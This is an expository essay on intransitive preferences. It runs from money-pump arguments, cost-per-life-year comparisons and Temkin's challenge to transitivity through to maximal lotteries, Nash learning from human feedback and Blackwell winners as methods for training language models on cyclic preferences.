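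Even a sum well above 200 would not show that the weights depend on the sizes of the gaps, since the judge might misread one pair every time. To isolate the effect of gap-dependent weights, an experimenter would need to control the gaps on each objective and predict the direction of the cycle in advance, as Tversky did with his gambles. The experimenter could then compare a model with gap-dependent weights against a mixture of fixed rankings, using pairs not used to fit either model.

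None of the three studies of cycles in judges does this. Xu and colleagues control for order but do not test for a mixture of rankings. Jahan and colleagues ask each question three times and keep the majority answer, which reduces noise but hides any switching between rankings. Chawla and colleagues come closest, because they repeat every comparison under fixed conditions, but they compare a mixture only with a single ranking. Their moral dilemmas would suit the missing experiment because the people in them differ in known ways, such as age, occupation and whether they were crossing legally. A researcher could check whether a model gives legality more weight when the two people are close in age.

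## What does an agent lose by weighing objectives inconsistently?

An agent with cyclic preferences may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates such preferences with an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She will give up $500 for a higher rank but not $1,000, so she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

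The dean has already offered her A. He charges her $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She prefers each new contract to the last by more than $20, so she accepts every swap. She ends up with A again, $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump, and some use the example to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

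### What the pump assumes

The academic must prefer each new contract by enough to pay something for it. A forum post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, objects that a small enough payment may not exist. The dean could lower the expected fee by charging $1 with only a tiny probability, but nobody can produce events of arbitrarily low probability. This objection applies only to an agent whose preferences are extremely slight.

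Her preferences must also stay the same throughout. If she came to like C less between the first offer and the second, she would be paying because she had changed her mind, which can happen to anyone. The dean also can't rely on knowing more than she does, because a well-informed swindler can cheat even someone whose preferences are consistent.

The original story also assumes that she judges each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that she knows three offers are coming and that only the third costs money. She can foresee that if she accepts B at the second offer, she will then pay $20 to swap it for A. She would rather keep C than end up with A and $20 less, so she accepts C, refuses B and loses no money.

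*Money-Pump Arguments* responds by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her in peace with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She again reasons backwards:

- At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
- The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B.
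- Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending up with B, and she prefers A to B even at a cost of $20.

The agent pays for a contract she could have kept for nothing, and this time she pays because she has foresight. With a longer series of offers, she could lose more than $1 million. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* presents another version, based on dominance, that is also designed to work on agents with foresight.

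### Sticking to a plan and refusing to go back

Some philosophers recommend resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it. The academic could resolve to refuse every offer and keep A. If the dean then reaches his last offer, she has to turn down C, although she prefers it to A and her earlier refusals no longer affect what she can get. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this approach because it holds that a choice should depend only on the options still open. Resolute choice saves her money, but it overrides one of the preferences in the cycle.

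A simpler defence is to refuse any swap that leads back to an option already given up. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out that such rules end the trading but let the order of the offers decide the result. When three options form a cycle, the one offered last always wins. If the dean wants B, an associate professor, he can ask her to choose between A and C first. She picks C, which rules out A, and then swaps C for B because she prefers B.

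The agent also has to recognize inferior copies of what it gave up. The three replies' scores on safety, helpfulness and format are a = (3, 2, 1), b = (1, 3, 2) and c = (2, 1, 3). An agent that prefers whichever reply is better on more objectives swaps a for b, then b for c. It then swaps c for a new reply scoring (2.9, 1.9, 0.9), which is safer and more helpful than c. The agent has never held the same reply twice, yet the last one is worse than the first on every objective. To prevent this, it would have to refuse any option dominated by one it once held.

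These losses depend on someone making the right offers in the right order. But an agent can also lose without being exploited. For example, the agent that moved back and forth between two states never collected a reward.

### A dominated total without a cycle

Weights that depend only on the task cannot produce a cycle within a task, but they can still leave the agent with less of every objective than it could have had. Suppose each option is scored as (safety, helpfulness). In task 1, the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 2), weighting safety at 3 and helpfulness at 1. The weighted totals are 3 and 2, so it picks (1, 0). In task 2, it chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights are 1 and 3. The totals are 2 and 3, so it picks (0, 1). Across both tasks it gets (1, 1), while the options it rejected would have given it (2, 2).

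| Choice in task 1 | Choice in task 2 | Sum of scores | Weights that lead to these choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | Safety counts more than twice as much in both tasks |
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | Neither objective counts twice as much as the other |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | Helpfulness counts more than twice as much in both tasks |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 and 1 in task 1, 1 and 3 in task 2 |

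The agent ends up with (1, 1) when it could have had (2, 2). In task 1 it refused to give up one point of safety for two points of helpfulness, and in task 2 it refused to give up one point of helpfulness for two points of safety. Accepting both trades would have gained it a point on each objective. Harsanyi's theorem implies the same kind of waste for uncertain prospects, but the outcomes here are certain.

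One set of positive weights for both tasks cannot lead to a dominated total. Let x₁ and x₂ be the options the agent picks in the two tasks, let y₁ and y₂ be any others it could have picked, and let W be the weighted sum. Since the agent picks the best option in each task,

W(x₁) ≥ W(y₁) and W(x₂) ≥ W(y₂)

Adding these gives

W(x₁ + x₂) ≥ W(y₁ + y₂)

If y₁ + y₂ dominated x₁ + x₂, it would have a higher weighted sum under any positive weights, which contradicts this inequality. The same proof works for any number of tasks and objectives. The weights must be positive because an agent that gave helpfulness no weight might pick (1, 0) over (1, 5). They need to match across tasks only up to a common factor, so weights of 3 and 1 in one task and 6 and 2 in the other are safe.

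Varying the exchange rate makes waste possible but not inevitable. Suppose two tasks each offer (3, 0) or (0, 4), where the first number is safety and the second is helpfulness. An agent that favours safety in the first task and helpfulness in the second gets a total of (3, 4), and no other pair of choices dominates that. An agent with fixed weights would choose the same option both times, unless its weights made the options tie. A designer who wants a balance could therefore prefer the result of the varying weights.

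The proof also assumes that scores add across tasks, so that a point gained in one can make up for a point lost in the other. This fails if a safety point stands for a different amount of harm in each task. It can also fail when the points are the same size but different people use the chatbot for each task, because moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) then makes the first group less safe and the second group safer. Some losses also cannot be made up by gains elsewhere, such as a leaked password, which careful answers to other questions do not undo.

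### The price of a year of life

Public health is a real case where scores plausibly add. Every programme that saves lives trades money for years of life, at a rate given by its cost per life-year. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 such programmes and found large differences. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, extended the comparison to 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

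Tammy Tengs and John Graham followed this in 1996 by estimating the loss from these differences. They had national figures for 185 measures, which together cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. According to Tengs's summary for a think tank, the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years, about twice as many.

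One of Tengs's examples has the same structure as the two tasks. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per life-year, but a fifth of black newborns went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have added 192 years of life, compared with the roughly three days that the money bought at the plants.

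The remedy here is also a single cut-off, in this case a cost per life-year. If the government funds every measure below it and none above it, no other way of spending the same money saves more years. A cut-off of about $600,000 would have used up the existing $21.4 billion, though that doesn't make it the right figure. Someone who valued a year of life at $100,000 would spend less in total and, by Tengs's account, still save more years than the existing mix did.

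Tengs also compared this rule with simpler ones, using ten measures and a fixed budget of about $210 million.

| How to spend the money | Life-years saved per year |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most life-years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per life-year first | 9,325 |

Here the gain over the existing pattern is 22 per cent, much less than the doubling estimated for all 185 measures. The size of the waste depends on which measures are compared and how much their exchange rates differ.

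### Disputes over the estimate

Tengs and Graham also estimated the gain at 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called the failure to save them "statistical murder". In 2001 he was nominated to head the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling testified against him. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) criticizes both the estimate and how people used it.

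Her most damaging point is about measures that were never put into effect. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs said that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as wholly unused. At least 59 environmental measures that the agency never put into effect must have counted as at least partly in use, so Tengs and Graham would have been reallocating money that nobody was spending. Some measures also appeared more than once, including emission controls at phosphorus plants, which appeared five times.

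Tengs defended the main claim in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Tengs relied on experts' estimates that some firms had adopted the unused measures voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that firms would choose to spend millions of dollars for each life saved, and notes that Tengs and Graham did not publish the estimates for each measure. Without those estimates, nobody can work out how much of the gain would remain after a correction.

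Heinzerling also objects to what the study counted. It left out non-fatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, both of which environmental rules help to prevent. It discounted future years of life by 5 per cent a year, so the last of 42 extra years counted as about an eighth of a year. This penalizes measures against cancer, which often develops decades after exposure. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too.

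An omitted objective can make consistent weights look inconsistent. Suppose a rule costs $1 million and saves one year of life, but also prevents 100 illnesses that a regulator values at $9,000 each. After subtracting $900,000 for the illnesses, she is spending $100,000 on the year of life. She may be using the same exchange rates as someone who funds a medical programme at $100,000 per life-year. This possibility weakens the comparison between medicine and toxic substances, but matters less when comparing measures with similar benefits.

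Finally, Heinzerling shows that more than half of the estimated potential gain was in medicine rather than regulation, and that less than 2 per cent could have come from moving the EPA's resources between its own programmes. Her criticisms concern whether the scores were accurate and complete, and whether the money existed. They don't affect the proof that using one exchange rate avoids a dominated total.

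### Cycles that nobody can exploit

Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that the penalties for cyclic choice are at least a nuisance, but deny that they make every cycle irrational, because in some situations the value of choosing an option depends on what the chooser rejects. Their clearest case is a bet on a race between two runners, with a fixed prize for picking the winner. With the following times, adapted from one of their examples, a different runner is the better bet in each pairing.

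| Runner | Possible times in minutes |
|---|---|
| A | Always 13 |
| B | 14 with probability 0.6, otherwise 11 |
| C | 15 with probability 0.4, otherwise 12 |

A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent. To win as often as possible, a gambler should bet on A against B, B against C, and C against A.

The money pump fails here. If the gambler has bet on A against B, she won't pay to switch to C, because C is not in the race. She might pay to switch to a bet on B against C, which raises her chance of winning from 60 to 64 per cent. She would then stop, because neither of the other races offers better odds. The races can be ranked consistently by those odds, even though the runners can't be ranked consistently. One penalty remains, because whoever schedules the races can favour a particular runner.

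Bar-Hillel and Margalit find a similar example about pies less convincing. Suppose apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry than cherry, and cherry than apple. Someone who cared only about having the tastier of two pies would choose in a cycle. But people also care how good the pie is, and most would rather eat a delicious pie that is second best than a horrible one that is the best available. A chatbot developer who only wants to win head-to-head contests is like the gambler, while a user who reads a single reply is more like the person eating the pie.

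Regret can also make a choice depend on what was rejected. Suppose you buy shares and gain $800 the next day. You might prefer this to a $900 gain on investments you had forgotten, because you enjoy having chosen well. You might also prefer the $900 to a $1,000 gain on shares you kept when you had just sold an equal number, because you would regret the sale. Yet you might prefer the $1,000 to the $800, because the extra $200 outweighs the regret. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that this cycle can't be exploited as a money pump either, but add that a person who learned to feel less regret might end up with more money.

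Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend some other cycles only because the method that produces them is convenient. Suppose a committee awards a scholarship by comparing students who have each taken two of three subjects. X has an A in English and a B in mathematics, Y has an A in history and a B in English, and Z has an A in mathematics and a B in history. In an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy, people gave more weight to a score that both candidates had than to one that only one of them had. If the committee does the same, X beats Y on English, Y beats Z on history, and Z beats X on mathematics. The committee could avoid the cycle by scoring each student separately, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit think a quick comparison may be worth an occasional inconsistency. This defence is weaker for a computer system that can add up the scores with very little computation.

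They conclude that true preferences, where people have them, may never cycle, even though choices can. They admit that this is hard to test, because people's choices are their only evidence of what people prefer.

### Temkin's challenge to transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin takes the more radical view that "better than" itself may not be transitive. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), he reports that nearly everyone in his audiences thinks it better to suffer a pain for some time than a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone also thinks it better to live a very long life with one extra mosquito bite a month than the same life with two years of torture, however long the life.

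Together these answers form a cycle. Suppose we start with the torture and repeatedly make the pain slightly milder but much longer. By the first answer, every step makes things worse, so the final life, with only the extra bites, should be worse than the one with torture, but by the second answer it is better.

Temkin explains this by saying that goodness may be "essentially comparative". Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, describes this as the idea that the factors that matter in comparing two alternatives may depend on which alternatives they are. For example, duration matters a great deal when comparing two similar pains, but hardly at all when comparing torture with a mosquito bite. The weights then depend on the pair being compared, which, by Tversky's theorem, can easily lead to cycles.

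Temkin used to conclude that transitivity is false. He now claims only that transitivity and the two answers cannot all be right. He is reluctant to give up any of them and cannot decide which to reject.

Some critics would drop one of the answers. If each step makes the pain 10 per cent milder and doubles its length, 66 steps reduce it to a thousandth of its original strength, and it then lasts about 150 billion billion years. Few people can have reliable intuitions about such a life. Temkin responds that the same problem arises with many people living at once. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, notes that people tend to undervalue large numbers in those cases too, and that in the only relevant study he knows of, just a minority of respondents gave both of the answers that create the conflict.

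Muñoz accepts that the answers may conflict with transitivity but disputes Temkin's explanation. When Temkin was considering buying a fireplace, the basic model seemed worth more than $800 to him and a better one seemed worth another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz suggests that this cycle of preferences, like the cycles in majority voting, comes from the rule for combining fixed scores. In a reply to another critic, Temkin still links failures of transitivity to essentially comparative value.

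Other critics accept that value can depend on the alternatives but deny that this threatens transitivity. Handfield takes this position in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, and Voorhoeve applies it to a choice between three groups of patients. A doctor can save one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. Suppose she should choose the 10,000 over the one, the billions over the 10,000, and the one over the billions.

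Voorhoeve explains these choices with a principle that adds up people's claims to be helped but ignores any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing one. A very slight impairment counts when the alternative is to cure a considerable impairment, but not when someone's life is at stake. Curing the slight impairment is therefore a different option in each situation, and once the doctor describes the options that way, her preferences no longer cycle.

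This defence needs a limit on when options can be redescribed as different. Otherwise the academic could say that a professorship she paid for is a different option from one she could have kept for nothing, and no series of choices would count as inconsistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* allows a distinction only where it is rational to care about the difference. Voorhoeve requires only that the difference be a reason for choosing under the moral view being discussed. His test therefore shows whether the doctor's choices fit her principle, but not whether the principle is good.

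Redescription also makes choosing harder in practice. People often choose between several cars by test-driving two, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. Temkin points out that this method works only if "better than" is transitive. On Voorhoeve's view it still works, but the doctor must know all the available options before she starts, because whether a claim counts depends on the strongest claim that competes with it. When all three groups are available, the claims of those with the very slight impairment don't count, and she should save the 10,000. If she learns about the dying patient only after choosing the billions over the 10,000, she has to compare those two groups again.

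## How can one choose when preferences do cycle?

If a cycle comes from random error or careless weighting, a designer can often remove it by scoring each option separately. But it may come from real disagreement between people, and the designer still has to choose. If most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, then most will prefer some other option to whichever one the designer picks.

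She can do better by choosing at random. Suppose the preferred option in each of those pairs wins two thirds of the time, and she picks the options with probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c). Option c beats a by the same margin that a beats b, so this lottery at least ties on average with always picking a only if p(c) ≥ p(b). It at least ties with b only if p(a) ≥ p(c), and with c only if p(b) ≥ p(a). All three conditions hold only when the probabilities are equal, so she should pick each option a third of the time.

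Economists call this a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced it to machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* as the "von Neumann winner", because John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it exists. The theorem applies to a game in which two players each choose an option without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose option people prefer scores points equal to the margin of preference. Because the rules treat both players alike, the theorem implies that some lottery over the options at least ties on average with anything the opponent does. Linear programming, a standard computing technique, finds this lottery quickly when there are few options.

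When three options form a cycle with unequal margins, each option's probability of being chosen is proportional to the margin between the other two. The table gives percentages.

| a beats b | b beats c | c beats a | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 90 | 70 | 60 | 29 | 14 | 57 |

In the second row, c is the most likely choice, although it wins only 45 per cent of its comparisons on average, against 65 per cent for a. Only b beats c, and b is seldom chosen because a beats it by a large margin. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on every pair would rank a highest. Ranked pairs, a voting method that accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle, would do the same. It suits a designer who cannot accept a random choice, but 60 per cent of people would prefer c to a.

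### Adding and removing options

In the analytic hierarchy process, adding an exact copy of one option could reverse the order of two others. A maximal lottery avoids this fault. If the designer adds a copy of a to the equal cycle, the two copies share a's one-third probability, and b and c keep theirs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. For example, if people very slightly prefer a new version of a to the old one, and the two do equally well against b and c, the new version gets the whole third, though a user would hardly notice the change.

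The lottery depends on the menu. If only a and b are available, it always picks a. Adding c gives b a one-third chance, although people still prefer a to b. This violates property α, because b is acceptable on the larger menu but not on the smaller one. The property still holds for whole lotteries, because a lottery that ties with or beats everything on a large menu continues to do so after the designer removes options it never picks.

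*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that maximal lotteries also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, a central condition in Arrow's theorem. The example with b is consistent with this because the choice from any menu depends only on comparisons between the options on that menu.

### When the lottery settles on one reply

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of replies ties, the lottery always picks the same reply if a majority prefers it to each of the others, and otherwise mixes at least three replies. The lottery can therefore settle on one reply even when others form a cycle. In one of their examples, three replies form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, so the lottery always picks the fourth. A mixture can also leave out part of a cycle. In another example, all four replies form one cycle, and the lottery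 picks three of them with probability one third each and never picks the last.

They also study how often one reply beats all the others when labellers rank the replies at random, or nearly so. With three labellers, the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of replies, so with a hundred times as many replies it is about a tenth as large. Liu and colleagues conclude that training towards the lottery is likely to preserve minority preferences, but this depends on no reply beating all the others. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two replies, the lottery always picks it, and the other 49 per cent never get the reply they prefer.

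### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can write far too many replies for anyone to list, so developers have to approximate the lottery by training. Munos and colleagues call their method Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the reward model with their preference model, which compares two replies directly. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

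maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only its own policy. For a single prompt with a finite list of replies, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

A model can be trained by competing against itself, but it may keep cycling between the replies, as it may under GDPO with groups of two. The average of all the policies from training can approach the equilibrium, but keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

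The update rule of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, avoids this by pulling the model back towards a fixed reference policy μ, usually the model before this training. At step t it first blends the current policy πₜ with the reference:

m(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

It then makes each reply y more likely the more often y beats the blend:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η P(y beats m))

Here η is the learning rate and τ sets the strength of the pull. If the reference writes the three replies equally often, blending lowers the share of whichever reply has become most common. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy itself converges, and that after T steps its distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This is the equilibrium of a game that penalizes departures from the reference. Halving τ brings that game closer to the original but makes the bound four times as large.

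They tested a version for language models on summarizing text. The model's opponent was a blend of itself and the original model, and a larger language model judged the summaries. The table shows how often the judge preferred each version to a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

| Weight of the original model in the opponent | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 (competes only with itself) | 48.9 |
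| 0.125 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 1 (competes only with the original) | 14.8 |

Munos and colleagues warn against concluding from this that reward models are worse, because the two approaches learned from different preference models and nobody tuned the settings carefully. The best figure is also the highest of several attempts.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a more direct demonstration. A language model trained on cyclic preferences between three colours learned to name each colour about 33 per cent of the time.

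Results on realistic tasks are harder to interpret. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent. However, GPT-4o also supplied some of the training replies, rated the others and judged the final test, and each result comes from a single run. The practical version of the method also departs from the theory by rating each reply separately and training on pairs whose ratings differ widely. The training pairs for a prompt therefore cannot form a cycle, so the gains are not evidence that handling cycles helps.

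Computation is another drawback. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard version of the training can do exponentially worse as the pull towards the reference weakens, because the model explores too little. The paper proposes a method that explores deliberately and removes this exponential dependence. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that another algorithm eventually approaches the original equilibrium quickly with no pull at all, provided that some equilibrium gives every reply a positive probability, which is impossible if any reply loses to all the others.

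### A separate comparison for each objective

The methods so far start from one overall preference between each pair. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) keeps a separate table of comparisons for each objective and does not fix weights in advance. The designer specifies a target set of the win-rate combinations she would accept. The Blackwell winner is the lottery whose win rates against its worst opponent come closest to that set. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956.

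Suppose a self-driving car can follow policy A, which 90 per cent of people find more comfortable, or policy B, which 90 per cent find quicker. The designer wants a win rate of at least 40 per cent on both objectives, and measures the distance from this target by the larger of the two shortfalls.

| Choice | Lowest win rate for comfort | Lowest win rate for speed | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
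| Always A | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Always B | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Each half the time | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The even mixture is the Blackwell winner, but no weighted sum of the two tables makes it the only winner. A wins outright if comfort has more than half the weight, B wins outright if comfort has less, and every mixture ties if the weights are equal. Conversely, Bhatia and colleagues prove that a suitable target set can reproduce the result of any fixed weights.

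They tested the idea on five simulated driving policies, which 50 people compared overall and on five objectives, including predictability and collision risk. One policy won the overall comparison and also came first under all nine sets of weights they tried. They then computed a Blackwell winner, which is a mixture of the policies, for each of two target sets chosen beforehand. In a second group of 41 people, 66 per cent preferred one mixture to the single winning policy, but 71 per cent preferred the single policy to the other mixture. If people had no preference between the first mixture and the single policy, a result at least this favourable to the mixture would occur 3 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent after allowing for two attempts, so the evidence is modest. The opposite results also show that the outcome depends heavily on the target set, which the designer still has to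 choose.

Mixing policies at random is easier to justify for a car than for a chatbot. The simulated car drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so a passenger could experience a blend of them, whereas a chatbot that randomly chooses between a safe reply and a helpful one gives each user only one.

### Long sequences of decisions

Applying these games to a long task requires choosing what to compare. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, compare single moments. In their Markov decision contest, a preference function gives how strongly the user prefers one combination of state and action to another. They compare two policies by drawing a random moment from the long run of each and averaging the preference over such draws. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on this average.

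At least one optimal policy for the contest provably needs no memory. It chooses actions from the current state alone, though the choice may be random. An agent that balances its total rewards generally does need memory, because its goal depends on the whole history, whereas a contest compares individual moments. The proof assumes that, under any fixed policy, the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started.

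The same assumption keeps exact computation manageable. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the linear program that solves the contest has only 51 variables. For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues give an approximate algorithm whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. This guarantee applies to an average of the policies tried, because the algorithm may keep cycling through policies without settling on one.

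They tested it on 13 simulated robot tasks against an earlier method and report that it learned significantly more efficiently overall. Eleven tasks used ordinary rewards, which cannot produce cycles. In one of the other two, one moment of a robot's walking was preferred to another if it was better on two of three features, and the optimal policy divided its time equally among the three features.

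### A different lottery for each task

A lottery can also vary with the task, as weights do. To find the best AI systems for each prompt or user group, *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context and counts every system with a positive probability as a winner. Someone who needs a single system can pick from the winners by another standard, such as cost.

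People usually compare only a few systems on any one prompt, so a program has to estimate the missing comparisons, and its errors carry over to the lottery. Ma and colleagues reduce these errors with a correction that accounts for which comparisons people were shown. They measure the remaining error by the largest average margin by which any opponent could beat the lottery, which is zero at a true equilibrium.

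| Method | Ten language models, 8,742 prompts | Five driving agents, 256 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lottery for each context | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Bradley–Terry scores for each context | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

Separate lotteries did best on both tests. For language models the advantage was small, and the lotteries were still far from equilibrium. The best opponent's margin against them was 0.380, which is equivalent to winning 69 per cent of the time, ignoring ties.

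### How good is the winner?

An equilibrium guarantees only that no opponent wins more than half the time on average. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that there is a policy that writes k replies, lets the user pick one, and wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any model that writes a single reply. With nine replies, that is 90 per cent. Sampling more replies from the equilibrium policy may not reach this rate. If 51 per cent of people prefer one reply to every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that reply, so all nine samples are the same.

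The guarantee also does not reflect how much better one reply is than another. The replies scoring (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) form a cycle under majority over objectives, so the lottery chooses each with probability one third. If the first reply's safety score rose from 3 to 30, neither the majorities nor the lottery would change. Percentages of people can mislead in the same way. The recipe that suited most users slightly better but endangered those with an allergy won 58 per cent of pooled comparisons, so the lottery would always choose it over the alternative.

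*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* bounds how much average value the equilibrium can lose. Suppose each reply's value to a person lies between 0 and 1, and people choose as in a Bradley–Terry model with the difference in value multiplied by a number s. When s is large and each person makes one comparison, the best possible average value is, in the worst case, about s/2 times what the equilibrium achieves. No method that uses only these comparisons has a better worst case, and for an ordinary reward model the ratio can reach at least about s. If s is 20, a reply worth 0.1 more wins 88 per cent of the time, and the equilibrium could achieve as little as roughly a tenth of the best possible average value.
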